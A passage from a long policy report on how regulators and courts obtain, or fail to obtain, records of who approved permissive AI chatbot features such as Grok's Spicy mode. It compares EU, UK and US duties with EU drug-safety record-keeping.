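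The assessments X did carry out are not reassuring either. Vergnolle found that the reports treated the protection of minors mainly as a matter of checking ages and controlling access to the platform. One report described child sexual abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" but classed its spread as a "low risk item" because the company judged its controls adequate. If X's supporting documents show who made this judgement about residual risk, and on what evidence, they would be among the more valuable papers in the case.

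The Commission had published no findings on Grok by early December 2026, and Vergnolle, writing on December 3, treated the outcome as undecided. That same day, the Commission issued preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements, more than two and a half years after opening proceedings in April 2024. At that pace, it would issue preliminary findings on Grok in the autumn of 2028. It may well move faster when the material includes images of children, but it could easily still be collecting evidence after the retention order expires.

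### Whether a company can choose what to assess

Vergnolle's finding supports a broader objection to laws of this kind. If a company decides which of its features are risky enough to assess, it can leave out the ones it would rather not examine, and its records will describe its safer products. Vergnolle argues that platforms should not be able to "carve out integrated services at will" and wants the Commission to define what counts as a related system.

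Other reviewers have found problems with what the companies do include. *Five critical lessons from three years of DSA risk assessments* (2026), a brief by the European legal nonprofit ECNL, examined reports from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X. EDRi's summary of the brief, *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments*, notes some progress but major remaining gaps. Earlier scrutiny had found too little analysis of how design choices create risk and little solid data on whether safeguards worked. The first yearly report by the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, doesn't do much to correct this. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), a critique of that report, calls it largely a descriptive compilation.

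Failing to make a required assessment can itself be a breach. The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for failing to make one, whether intentionally or negligently, and it doesn't have to identify who approved the feature. The Commission has shown in its case against Meta that it is willing to make this argument. One of the two charges in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) is that Meta did not adequately analyse the risk of scam advertisements or assess how severe and probable it was. In October 2026, Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation into Meta's compliance with British assessment duties, described in *Investigation into Meta’s compliance with illegal content risk assessment duties* (2026).

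The reply is right about the law, and the threat of a fine should make companies more careful about what they leave out. But enforcement has been slow. The Commission's finding that the scam risk remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual reports is still preliminary. If X never assessed the editor, a decision against X would establish that fact and perhaps cost the company a great deal of money, but nobody could recover the tests it did not run or the objections it did not invite. Wider records of the decision might survive, which is why the retention order matters more than the three-year rule.

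### Ofcom and the limits of British law

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 imposes a similar assessment duty, without the threshold of 45 million users. Services on which people share content must make a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risk from illegal content. They must also update it before making any significant change, as the Law Society Gazette's *British watchdog opens Grok AI illegal-content probe* (2026) and the law firm Katten's summary, *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms*, explain. Section 23 requires them to keep a written record of each assessment, including how they carried it out and what they found. The duty to assess illegal content took effect on March 16, 2025. By the time the image editor arrived in December, X should have had a written assessment and, if the editor was a significant change, an updated one.

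Ofcom contacted X on January 5, 2026, and opened a formal investigation a week later. It then sent X legally binding requests for information, and a company that answers such requests inaccurately, incompletely or late can expect a fine (Ofcom, 2026). Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, records that Ofcom also planned a "behavioural audit" for February and March, in which its researchers would test X and Grok on their own accounts and devices. Such an audit produces evidence that does not depend on the company's files. But it cannot show what somebody approved in December, because it only tests how Grok behaved in February, after X had made changes.

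Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that accounts X had not verified as adult could, under certain conditions, reach age-restricted pornography. X fixed this as soon as Ofcom raised it. In October, Ofcom stopped investigating whether X had met its duties to protect children, including its duty to assess risks to them, so that it could concentrate on illegal content. It made no findings on the duties it set aside and may return to them.

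That is a sensible use of limited staff, since the images that caused the scandal were potentially illegal. But the children's risk assessment would probably reveal more about an adult mode than any other document, because it should contain the company's view of how many minors would get in. Ofcom has no current plan to judge it. Ofcom also didn't include the record-keeping duty in section 23 among the provisions it listed when it opened the case. As of mid-October, it had issued no provisional notice against X and aimed to publish another update before the end of the year. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

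British law covers even less of the standalone Grok service. Ofcom said in February that the Act does not generally cover images that a chatbot creates for one person without searching the internet, unless they are pornographic or other users of the chatbot can see them. It therefore could not investigate Grok's separate app for creating illegal images. It was still considering whether to investigate xAI over age checks for pornography.

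The Act would have covered even less of OpenAI's planned adult mode. Its age-check rules for pornography that a service publishes itself do not apply to text-only material. Unless ChatGPT's search function brought the conversations within the Act, OpenAI could have launched a text-only erotic mode in Britain without having to assess it under this law, and so without any written record of an assessment. Ofcom noted that the government was looking at how to regulate chatbots.

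In its codes of practice for illegal content, the British regulator Ofcom recommends that a service make a named person accountable to its most senior governing body for compliance. That person is worth asking about an approval but might know nothing about it, because the role covers the service's overall compliance rather than individual launches.

### The Trade Commission's question about characters

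The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the only one of these regulators known to have asked companies directly how they approve this kind of product. In September 2025 it sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. *FTC Launches Inquiry into AI Chatbots Acting as Companions* (2025) lists the subjects of the inquiry, including how the companies "develop and approve characters", test for harm before and after release, make money from engagement, and enforce age limits.

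Full answers to the question would fill gaps in the public record. xAI would have to explain who had to agree before it released Ani, and Meta would have to explain the process behind the romantic companions that its safety staff opposed. The agency can require written answers under oath, so a vague or false reply is riskier than it would be in a letter to a senator.

The orders are still a limited way to find out who approved a feature. The FTC issued them under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without a specific law enforcement purpose. A company can describe its approval process accurately without admitting that it skipped the process for one character. In its announcement, the FTC asks about characters, which may not include a setting such as Spicy or an adult mode that changes what the ordinary assistant will write.

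Outsiders may also have to wait years for the results. The agency sent similar orders to nine social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024, describing their practices mostly in aggregate. From a similar report, readers could learn that some companies have no formal approval step for characters, but not which ones.

State attorneys general have brought consumer protection claims over Grok. Virginia's single claim alleges misrepresentation and concealment (Robinson, 2026, *Oregon and Virginia sue SpaceX over what Grok's makers said about safety*). To prove it, the state needs evidence of what the company knew when it made its safety claims. That evidence may overlap with the approval record, but the state could win without learning who approved Spicy.

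### Standing duties compared

An investigation begins after something has gone wrong, but other laws require companies to create or keep records all the time. The table compares these laws on the points that matter for an approval record.

| Law | Who is covered | Which record | How long, or how often | Who may see it | Would it show who approved an adult mode? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Designated platforms and search engines with 45 million or more monthly EU users | Risk assessments and supporting documents | At least three years | The Commission and the national regulator; the public gets an edited report | Not by requirement; it calls for a risk assessment |
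| UK Online Safety Act | Services where users share content, and search services | Written record of each risk assessment | No number of years in the Act itself | Ofcom | No; it calls for a risk assessment |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with more duties for the most powerful | Technical documentation, including test results | Ten years for the copy held by a non-EU provider's representative | The EU's AI Office, on request | No; it covers the model, and severe risks |
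| EU code of practice | Companies that sign it | Model documentation; a report justifying the risks of the most powerful models | Ten years for model documentation | The AI Office | Only if the mode changed a systemic risk |
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | A public safety framework and a report on each new model | Five years for anything the company redacts | The public; state officials get further summaries | No; it calls for a framework for catastrophic risk |
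| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | A protocol on suicide and self-harm | Yearly report from July 2027 | The public and the state's suicide prevention office | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | A public safety framework and incident reports | Incident reports within 72 hours | The public and the state | No; it calls for a framework for catastrophic risk |
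| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | A safety framework, with independent audits | Audits every year from 2028 | The state and the auditors | No; it calls for a framework for catastrophic risk |

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025 to help companies comply with the AI Act, comes closest to requiring an approval record. A company that signs the safety chapter must explain in a Model Report why it considers a powerful model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions they would no longer be acceptable. It must also describe how it decided to proceed, including whether outsiders contributed to the decision, and must assign responsibility for these risks within the company. Someone with that report could answer most of the seven questions about a launch.

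The report is limited to a model and its systemic risks. Every signatory to the code must assess the risks of weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over the AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A signatory must also look for other systemic risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights, and it could conclude that emotional dependence on a companion used by a hundred million people is one of them. But the company makes that judgement itself, so Vergnolle's objection applies here too. An adult mode made by changing the instructions to an existing model might not lead to an updated report. The code is also voluntary. xAI signed only the safety chapter in 2025, and Meta declined to sign any of it.

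The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 to ban AI tools that "nudify" people, and the ban took effect in the first week of December. It applies to the worst use of Grok's image features much more directly than any documentation rule does. The ban also gives companies a practical reason to keep records, though it doesn't require them to. A company that offers sexual images of imaginary adults will want proof that it tested whether users could make such images of real people, and a record of how it responded to the results.

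California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals with catastrophic risk, which it defines by much the same thresholds of deaths and damage as OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. A large developer must explain in its own framework how it reviews its risk assessments when deciding to deploy a model, and what internal governance ensures that it does so. This requirement covers the approval process, but only for catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, the developer must also publish a report stating the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. A reader who compared two of these reports might notice that a restriction on sexual content had been removed, but would not learn who removed it.

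The retention rule in SB 53 is narrow. If a developer redacts part of a published document, for example to protect a trade secret, it must keep the unredacted information for five years. The rule does not cover the emails and drafts behind the document.

New York and Illinois have followed California's approach. New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in 2025 and rewrote it in 2026, based largely on California's text. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the trade publication The Paypers. The Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor could use internal papers to check a release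 against the company's own policy, a check AI Lab Watch made of xAI's coding model without such access. But an auditor checking a framework for catastrophic risk would have little reason to examine the records on an adult mode.

SB 243, California's law on companion chatbots, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, which would include most romantic companions. As signed in October 2025, it requires operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and to publish its details. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

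A company could comply with SB 243 and have no approval record. The operator has to maintain the protocol, but doesn't have to write down who decided to launch or what the tests found. The rule about minors applies only to users the operator knows are minors. When Fernhill's software mistakes a teenager for an adult, the company doesn't know the user is a minor and could argue that the duty never applied to that conversation. The law's main protection for children could therefore fail to cover these mistakes, even though the one-in-twelve error rate was what most needed somebody's approval.

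### Who can read what the company kept

Most of these records go to a regulator, and the public sees much less. Under the DSA, platforms publish their risk reports within three months of receiving their yearly audit, and can remove confidential information first. Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes to platforms' documents, found no mechanism for checking whether a company has altered a report after publishing it, and earlier versions are not publicly available. If X revised a published report to mention Grok, an outsider who had not saved the original might never notice.

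Asking the regulator for information has not worked well so far. When someone made a UK freedom of information request about X's response to Ofcom's enquiries, Ofcom relied on an exemption that doesn't allow the public interest to be weighed. There are good reasons for this secrecy, since companies hand over more candid material when they don't expect it to be published, and an early release could damage a case. But it means that a regulator may know who approved a feature years before the public does.

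The EU has had a similar dispute over a document that was meant to become public. In September 2024, someone complained to the European Ombudsman (2026), who investigates EU institutions, that the Commission had refused to release a large social media platform's 2023 risk assessment report. The Ombudsman found maladministration and closed the case on May 7, 2026. By then, the three-year period for keeping the documents behind a 2023 assessment had expired or was about to.

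## How approval records are lost

The Commission had the report that the Ombudsman's complainant wanted, but a company can lose the record of an approval much earlier, or never write one, often without anyone doing anything improper.

### Decisions made aloud and in disappearing chats

No first-hand version of the "Mark decision" on Meta's parental controls has become public. If Zuckerberg announced it in a meeting where nobody took notes, a longer retention period would not have helped. An investigator can only look for the first person who wrote the decision down and ask how they knew.

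A chat message is useful evidence of an approval only until it is deleted. At Google, one-to-one chats disappeared after 24 hours unless an employee changed the setting. Edelman's *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful* traces the practice to a 2008 memo that made "off the record" the default.

Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued Google in August 2020 over its Android app store. Google told the employees involved to keep relevant messages, but left each of them to decide which chats were relevant and to turn on chat history. After hearing witnesses, Judge James Donato concluded in *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law re Chat Preservation* (2023) that Google could have kept all these chats but chose not to, without working out the cost, and that it intended to keep the messages out of the case. At trial, he told jurors they could infer that the missing chats would have hurt Google,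 and Epic won.

Two other federal judges criticised the same practice without imposing a penalty. Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally monopolised internet search. He wrote that a company that leaves its employees to preserve evidence does so "at its own peril", and that his decision not to sanction Google did not exonerate it (Deccan Herald's *In landmark Google ruling, a warning to companies about preserving evidence*). In 2025 Leonie Brinkema, who heard the case on Google's advertising business, said that its disregard of evidence rules and misuse of legal privilege "may well be sanctionable". She did not need to decide whether to impose sanctions, because the government had won on the remaining evidence (Bloomberg Government's *Google Illegally Monopolized Ad Tech Markets, Judge Says*).

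Someone who wants to know who approved a permissive mode is worse off than the government was in those cases, because the surviving evidence may prove that a company broke the law without showing who made the decision. Donato's instruction let jurors assume that the missing messages were bad for Google, but they still could not know who wrote them. If Fernhill had used Google's chat settings, the message approving its adult mode could have been deleted before the mode launched.

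### What American courts can do about lost evidence

A US court can punish a company for losing evidence only if the company had a duty to keep it. This duty begins when the company reasonably expects a lawsuit, which may be well before anyone files one. In *Apple v. Samsung*, magistrate judge Paul Grewal found in 2012 that Samsung should have begun preserving emails in August 2010, when Apple presented its patent complaints to Samsung. Apple did not sue until April 2011. In the meantime, Samsung's email system kept deleting messages after two weeks unless employees saved them. Lucy Koh, the trial judge, later found that Apple had also started preserving its emails too late.

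Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e), in its current form since December 2015, governs lost electronic information. It applies only if the company should have kept the information for a lawsuit, lost it by failing to take reasonable steps, and cannot restore or replace it from another source. The rule would therefore usually not apply if a recipient had a copy on their laptop.

If the loss has harmed the other side, the judge may order only the measures needed to cure that harm. These might include making the company pay legal fees or letting the other side present evidence about the loss. The judge may impose severe penalties only if he or she finds that the company intended to deprive the other side of the information. The judge may then presume that the information was unfavourable to the company, tell the jury that it may or must presume this, or decide the case against the company.

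A court cannot impose those severe penalties for carelessness alone. If the product lead at Fernhill forgot to save his approval during a lawsuit, the court could make the company pay for the trouble this caused but could not tell jurors to assume the missing record was unfavorable to the company.

In January 2024 the FTC and the Justice Department's antitrust division responded to the spread of disappearing messages by announcing new wording for the preservation letters and document demands they send to companies. The new wording makes explicit that these cover collaboration tools and messages that delete themselves. The agencies also warned that companies that failed to produce such messages could face obstruction of justice charges. BakerHostetler's *Antitrust Sanctions* (2024), a law firm's account of Mehta's ruling, calls the preservation of chats "a top priority for courts and government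 enforcers". But the agencies were clarifying an existing duty, and their letters go to companies they are already investigating, so a product team that approves an adult mode before anyone has complained would probably never receive one.

### A launch in January and a complaint in November

Deleting records on a schedule is lawful until a duty to keep them arises. *Maybe Next Time Google Should Google Legal Hold* (2024), from ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, says the profession calls this "defensible deletion" and usually considers it good practice. But the schedule can delete an approval long before anyone asks for it. In the table, Fernhill launches its After Dark mode in January 2026 and its chat channel deletes messages after 90 days, but the first complaint arrives ten months after the launch.

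| Date | What happens | The approval message |
|---|---|---|
| January 12, 2026 | The product lead types "sounds like we're good for Thursday" | In the channel |
| January 15 | Fernhill launches After Dark | In the channel |
| April 12 | The message is 90 days old | Deleted |
| November 16 | A parent's lawyer threatens to sue, and Fernhill stops all deletion the same day | Gone for seven months; the oldest surviving message is from August 18 |

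If Fernhill had no reason to expect a lawsuit by April 12, it broke no preservation duty, and Rule 37(e) gives the parent no remedy for the lost message. The company acted promptly in November, but it saved only three months of conversation about a mode it had approved in January.

The parent's lawyer would argue that the duty began earlier. Fernhill had warned about errors in age prediction in its own risk assessment, so it could foresee that a teenager might be harmed. The argument has some force, but courts generally look for a more specific prospect of a lawsuit than knowing that a product might hurt someone. Otherwise every careful risk assessment would oblige a company to keep nearly everything, and companies might write fewer assessments.

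Fernhill could weaken its position by trying to keep the assessment secret. American law gives special protection to material that a party prepares in anticipation of litigation. If Fernhill claimed that protection for papers from January, it would be saying that it expected a lawsuit then. The parent's lawyer would ask why the channel was still deleting messages in April.

Records from two real launches may have been better protected than Fernhill's. Meta already had a duty to preserve evidence for New Mexico's lawsuit when it released its AI companions, which may be why the messages from early 2024 survived. Within weeks of the August 2025 launch of Grok's Spicy option, EPIC and other groups asked regulators to investigate. That request would have been a good reason to stop deleting messages while the approval was less than 90 days old, even though it was not a threat to sue. If a launch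 gets less attention, the first complaint may not come until after the records are deleted.

### Documents that change after approval

Many companies now give approval in a message that links to a shared document. Someone can later rewrite the document without changing the message, which then appears to approve text the approver never saw.

Uber, which passengers sued over sexual assaults, kept its emails and files in Google's archiving service. *Order Resolving Outstanding ESI Protocol Disputes* (Cisneros, 2024) explains that when Uber exported a linked document from the archive, it got the current version, not the one that existed when the email linking to it was sent. Magistrate judge Lisa Cisneros wrote that the earlier version could matter to "who knew what, when". The right version could be found by hand, but nobody had a working method for finding it automatically.

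Cisneros did not make Uber build one. She let the passengers choose up to 200 archived links, and Uber had to find the likely original version of each linked document. Uber also had to label linked documents that were missing or had changed. She reminded the company that it had chosen to store its data this way. Two hundred links would easily cover the approval of one feature, but the passengers' lawyers would first have to work out which links mattered.

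Uber still had its earlier versions, but in the 2013 case *Dunbar v. Google, Inc*, the earlier versions of relevant documents had not survived. The court declined to punish Google without evidence of a culpable state of mind. Under the current Rule 37(e), a court would probably also decline to impose the severe penalties, because overwriting a file is normal work and rarely looks like an attempt to hide it.

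Version histories can also help test claims like Meta's that the passages it removed from its chatbot standards were errors. In August 2026, a magistrate judge ordered Meta to hand over "collaborator" and "viewer" data for dozens of trial exhibits in the social media addiction litigation, according to Law360's *Meta Must Produce Collaborator Metadata In Addiction Suits*. For an approval, collaborator data could identify who added a permission, and viewer data could show whether the approver had ever opened the risk assessment. An approver who never opened it would find that hard to explain, though opening a file doesn't prove that someone read it.

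### Documents that exist but stay secret

Attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications made to obtain or give legal advice. This protection is useful because managers are more likely to ask whether a plan is lawful if the answer will stay private. But if a single email thread contains the lawyer's advice, the evidence about a feature and the decision to launch it, the company can withhold the whole thread, at least until a judge examines it.

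In its lawsuit over teenagers' mental health, the District of Columbia obtained four documents from Meta, but Meta then claimed privilege and took them back. The documents contained messages from between November 2022 and July 2023 in which researchers relayed or discussed advice from Meta's lawyers. On October 23, 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams ruled that Meta had to return the documents to the District.

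In *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, Williams describes the four documents. In two of them, researchers reported being advised to remove parts of their findings about teenagers' vulnerability because government investigators could use them. The third was about lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers, and the fourth was about a presentation for executives on the harmful content that teenagers saw. Williams notes that the lawyers had explicitly advised researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" their research.

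Williams based her ruling on the crime-fraud exception, under which privilege does not protect communications that further a crime, a fraud or similar misconduct. She found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed its lawyers' advice to obscure its liability in related litigation. Probable cause is a fairly low standard, and she said in a footnote that she was not deciding whether Meta had done this. Meta called the exchanges "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions" and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025).

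Williams refused to reconsider in January 2026, saying that Meta could not use "sleight of hand" to recharacterise the messages (Curley, 2026, *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs*). Meta then asked the DC Court of Appeals to overturn her orders through a writ of mandamus, an exceptional remedy for clear errors. The court refused on July 16. It would have stepped in only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" the finding of fraud, according to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026). Williams's ruling therefore stands, but the refusal does not establish that it was correct.

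Two California courts considered the same documents in January 2026 and reached the opposite conclusion from Williams. Two business groups, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, filed the *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) in support of Meta. It quotes the federal court as finding "no irreversible or unreviewable alteration of evidence", since versions from before and after the advice still existed. That court had read sworn statements from employees, which the groups said Williams had refused to consider. The state court also found no proof that Meta had destroyed or concealed evidence. The brief is partisan, but Field's *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* (2026) also reports the federal court's conclusion.

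The California courts had good reason to care whether the originals survived, because the other side could compare surviving originals with the edited versions. But keeping the original does not ensure that the person approving a product saw it. Law360's *'News To Me'* describes a trial in August 2026 at which the states revealed that Instagram's in-house lawyers had removed data from a teen-safety presentation before its chief executive saw it. The lawyers wanted to reduce his "litigation exposure risk", and he testified that "this is all news to me".

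If an approver sees a version of a presentation that leaves out some of the evidence, any feature they approve carries a risk they accepted without that evidence. An investigator who later finds only the original presentation could easily conclude that the approver knew more than they did. A good approval record therefore has to include the version the approver saw.

Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026) reports that in May 2026 federal magistrate judge Peter Kang ordered Meta to produce the original of a slide deck that its lawyers had urged the company to alter, but let it withhold the lawyers' messages. The states could therefore see what had changed in the deck, but not the lawyers' reasons.

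Companies can also claim privilege too broadly. In September 2026 a federal judge ordered Meta to recheck 300 of its privilege claims after plaintiffs complained of a "culture of privilege abuse". Law360's *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told* reports that the plaintiffs' evidence included Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", lawyers' shorthand for a document withheld as privileged. The next month Meta agreed to a much larger review under a retired judge.

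According to a plaintiffs' motion described in *Meta Accused of Hiding Evidence in Teen Addiction Lawsuits, Faces Sanctions* (Lozano, 2026), by mid-November Meta had reversed its position, at least in part, on about 93% of the documents it had re-examined. Tens of thousands of additional records came out more than 18 months after the original deadlines. The reversal rate may be lower among claims that nobody has rechecked. Meta says its lawyers acted in good faith and calls the plaintiffs' request for sanctions a litigation tactic. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers will hear arguments on December 14.

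Approving a launch is a business decision, and copying a lawyer into the email does not turn it into legal advice. A company that wants outsiders to be able to read its approvals could put the decision in one document and the legal advice in another. Otherwise the approval may be disclosed only after a long dispute, when the witnesses who could explain it have already testified.

### Files that nobody can find or explain

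An approval record that hasn't been deleted or withheld as privileged may still be useless if nobody knows where it is or what it refers to. Readers may not recognise a project name two years later, and they can't tell who gave a sign-off from "companions leadership" once the company has reorganised the team.

In American courts, Federal Rule 30(b)(6) offers a partial solution when the people who made a decision have left the company. It lets a party require the company to choose someone to testify on its behalf, even someone who took no part in the decision. The company must prepare that witness with the information reasonably available to it, so the answers depend on what it can still find. *Order Resolving Dispute Re* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) concerned a dispute between Meta and several states over whether Meta's witnesses were prepared for this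 kind of questioning.

xAI would be a difficult case, because SpaceX took over the company two months after the departures of its senior safety leaders became known. The files may have survived all of this, but an official following up on the European Commission's retention order might have to ask staff at SpaceX about a decision that xAI's former employees made. If the approval was a short message, the new owner might have the text without anyone who knew which build it covered.

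### Why companies delete, and whether the reasons apply to a signed approval

Companies have good reason to delete old chat messages, which contain personal information about employees and customers. European data protection law requires companies not to keep such information longer than they need it. This is a weak reason to delete a one-page approval. The approver's name is also personal information, but the company needs it for as long as it may have to explain the decision, and the approval can leave out the test users' names.

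Companies have a financial reason to delete messages even though storage is cheap, because lawyers have to read what a company keeps. Meta has to examine an average of at least 20,000 documents a week in its privilege review. A signed approval would add one page to that review and could save lawyers from searching thousands of messages for the same information.

The security argument for deletion still partly applies. An intruder can't steal what a company has deleted, and an approval for an adult mode might describe how teenagers get past the age check or which prompts defeat the filters. But the company could protect those details by storing them separately with restricted access and referring to them in the approval, without deleting the approver's name, the date or the conditions.

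Candour is the hardest reason to dismiss for not keeping records. People speak more freely when they don't expect a stranger to read their words in court, and a safety analyst may raise a half-formed worry in a chat but leave it out of a permanent file. A company can keep a signed approval without keeping every such remark, but the approver might describe the objections more blandly than people raised them in the meeting. Someone could also pressure the analyst to soften an objection before filing it.

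Companies are less open about another reason: a clear record can help their opponents in court. The Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice come close to saying so in their brief, which defends legal advice on avoiding documents that do not reflect a company's final position. The brief cites a guide for corporate lawyers called *Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell*, whose examples include employees who speculate beyond what they know or casually describe something as negligence. A company can fairly worry that a jury will mistake one employee's guess for the company's view, but this worry does not apply to a signed approval, which records the company's final position and comes from someone with the authority to speak for it.

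## How drug safety monitoring records decisions about risk

Drug companies have the same reasons as AI companies to delete old records, including the fear that a plaintiff's lawyer will read them to a jury. European law requires them to keep safety records anyway. A company needs a licence, called a marketing authorisation, to sell a medicine in the European Union. Once the medicine is on sale, the company must monitor its harms, record them and act on them, which is called pharmacovigilance. By the time these harms are found, many more patients have usually taken the medicine than took it in trials.

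*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 520/2012* contains the main rules on procedure and records. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* changed parts of it, with most changes applying from February 12, 2026. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) adds detailed guidance, known as good pharmacovigilance practices.

### From a single report to a decision

A case begins when somebody, often a doctor, suspects that a medicine has harmed a patient. Under the amended regulation, a report needs at least an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, a suspected reaction and a medicine. The reporter doesn't have to prove that the medicine caused the reaction. Companies and national authorities send the reports to an EU-wide database, Eudravigilance, using a shared medical vocabulary, so a search for one reaction finds cases from every country.

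A doctor who sees one case can rarely tell whether the medicine caused the harm, but a few hundred cases may show a pattern. EMA, national regulators and companies search the pooled reports for a "signal", which is information suggesting that a medicine may cause a harm nobody had linked to it, or that a known harm may differ from what people thought, for example by being more frequent or more severe. The link has to be likely enough to justify checking.

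Whoever finds the signal then validates it by checking whether the evidence justifies further analysis. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) lists factors to consider, including the number of cases after removing duplicates, their timing, other possible causes, and whether reactions increase with dose. If the evidence is too weak, the signal is "non-validated" and the analysis stops for now.

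A regulator that validates a signal enters it in a shared tracking system. Within 30 days, the regulator responsible for that medicine must decide whether to confirm the signal. Confirmation sends it to the EU's drug safety committee, the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee, which decides how urgent the signal is and whether more data is needed. Companies usually get two months to supply the data and the committee takes 60 days to assess it, according to EMA's *Questions & answers on signal management* (2026). The committee then adopts a recommendation. It may ask for a new warning, a further study or an inspection, or decide that routine monitoring is enough.

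Until August 2025, a company that detected a new signal in Eudravigilance had to validate it and tell regulators at once, but the Commission deleted that duty. Companies must still use the database, but they now handle ordinary signals through their own process and report validated ones in periodic safety updates. They should still notify regulators of an urgent problem within three working days. More of the decision trail for an ordinary signal therefore begins inside the company, so the company's own records matter more. EMA's 2017 guideline still describes the old duty, and EMA's web page *Good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* lists the necessary revisions as upcoming.

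### The person and the file

Every company that holds a marketing authorisation must have a "qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance". The company must show that this person has enough authority over the monitoring system to improve it, and record who takes over when they are away. If the name or contact details change, the company must tell EMA immediately.

The company also keeps a master file that describes the whole system, including the organisation, the databases, the contractors and the process for deciding on safety measures. It must keep the file under version control and index the documents. A logbook records changes to most of the file's main contents over the previous five years, with the date, the person responsible and, where appropriate, the reason. If Fernhill had kept such a log for its After Dark rules, the regulator could at least have seen who changed them.

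The logbook tracks the description of the system, not each decision about a medicine. For those decisions, the European Commission requires companies to be able to trace "decisions on safety concerns, including their date and the decision-making process". None of the main AI laws requires anything so close to an approval record. The Commission's wording doesn't expressly require the decision-maker's name, although it would be hard to document the process without it. Under EMA's guideline, the trail should also include the rationale.

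A third document, the risk management plan, describes how a company will identify, prevent or reduce a medicine's risks. The company submits it when applying for authorisation and updates it for as long as the medicine is on the market. Because the company writes the first version before the medicine goes on sale, a later reader can compare what it expected with what happened. The amended regulation also requires periodic safety updates to cover how the company carried out its risk-reduction measures and the results of any assessment of whether they worked.

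Inspectors can ask to see these records. The master file must be immediately available at the site where the company keeps it, and regulators can request copies of the logbook at regular intervals. People not directly involved in the work must audit the system. Since February 2026, when a company contracts out pharmacovigilance work, the contract must also include the outside firm's agreement to be audited and inspected. A similar clause could have helped the Commission obtain any Grok documents held at xAI.

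### How long the papers last

Companies must keep data and documents about an individual medicine for as long as its authorisation lasts and at least ten years afterwards. They must keep the description of the monitoring system for at least five years after formally ending the system. The European Commission left both periods unchanged in 2025. Regulators must keep their own records for the same periods.

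Suppose a company gets a medicine authorised in 2015, dismisses a safety signal in 2016, replaces its monitoring system in 2020 and gives up the authorisation in 2030. It must keep the record of the 2016 decision until at least 2040. The Digital Services Act's three-year rule would have let a company discard the supporting documents for a 2016 risk assessment in 2019.

But the two European periods can leave a gap. The company in this example could discard the description of its old system in 2025. An investigator in 2035 might then find that "the safety board" had dismissed the signal but have no organisation chart to show who was on it. A record that has to last for decades should include people's names and roles.

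The US rule on these records is simpler and weaker than the European one. Section 314.80 of the US drug regulations requires a company to keep records of all adverse drug experiences it knows about, including raw data and correspondence, for ten years. The period doesn't depend on when the product leaves the market, so a company could lawfully discard early records of a medicine it still sells. The rule covers reports of harm but, unlike the European rule, doesn't explicitly require companies to make their decision-making process traceable.

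### A decision to take no action

In July 2023 European regulators began to examine whether GLP-1 receptor agonists, a class of diabetes and obesity drugs that includes Ozempic and Wegovy, could cause suicidal thoughts. Iceland's medicines agency had raised the concern, and regulators were analysing about 150 reports (EMA, 2023).

*Communication of the President of the Office of 12 July 2023* (2023), a notice from Poland's medicines regulator, Urząd Rejestracji Produktów Leczniczych, states that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) review of GLP-1 drugs for a possible link to suicidal thoughts and self-harm began on July 3 and was expected to end in November. In November, however, the EMA committee asked the manufacturers for "further clarifications", according to BioSpace's *EMA Requests More Data from GLP-1 Drugmakers in Suicidal Ideation, Self-Harm Probe*. Because the expected end date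 was public, anyone could see that the review had overrun.

| Date | What happened | Document |
|---|---|---|
| July 3, 2023 | The review began with Ozempic, Saxenda and Wegovy | National regulator's notice |
| July 11, 2023 | EMA told the public about the review and the 150 reports | Numbered EMA statement |
| November 2023 | The committee asked companies for more data | Request to the companies, which EMA announced |
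| April 8–11, 2024 | The committee found that the evidence did not support a causal link | Published meeting highlights |
| After April 2024 | Companies keep watching for new evidence | Periodic safety updates |

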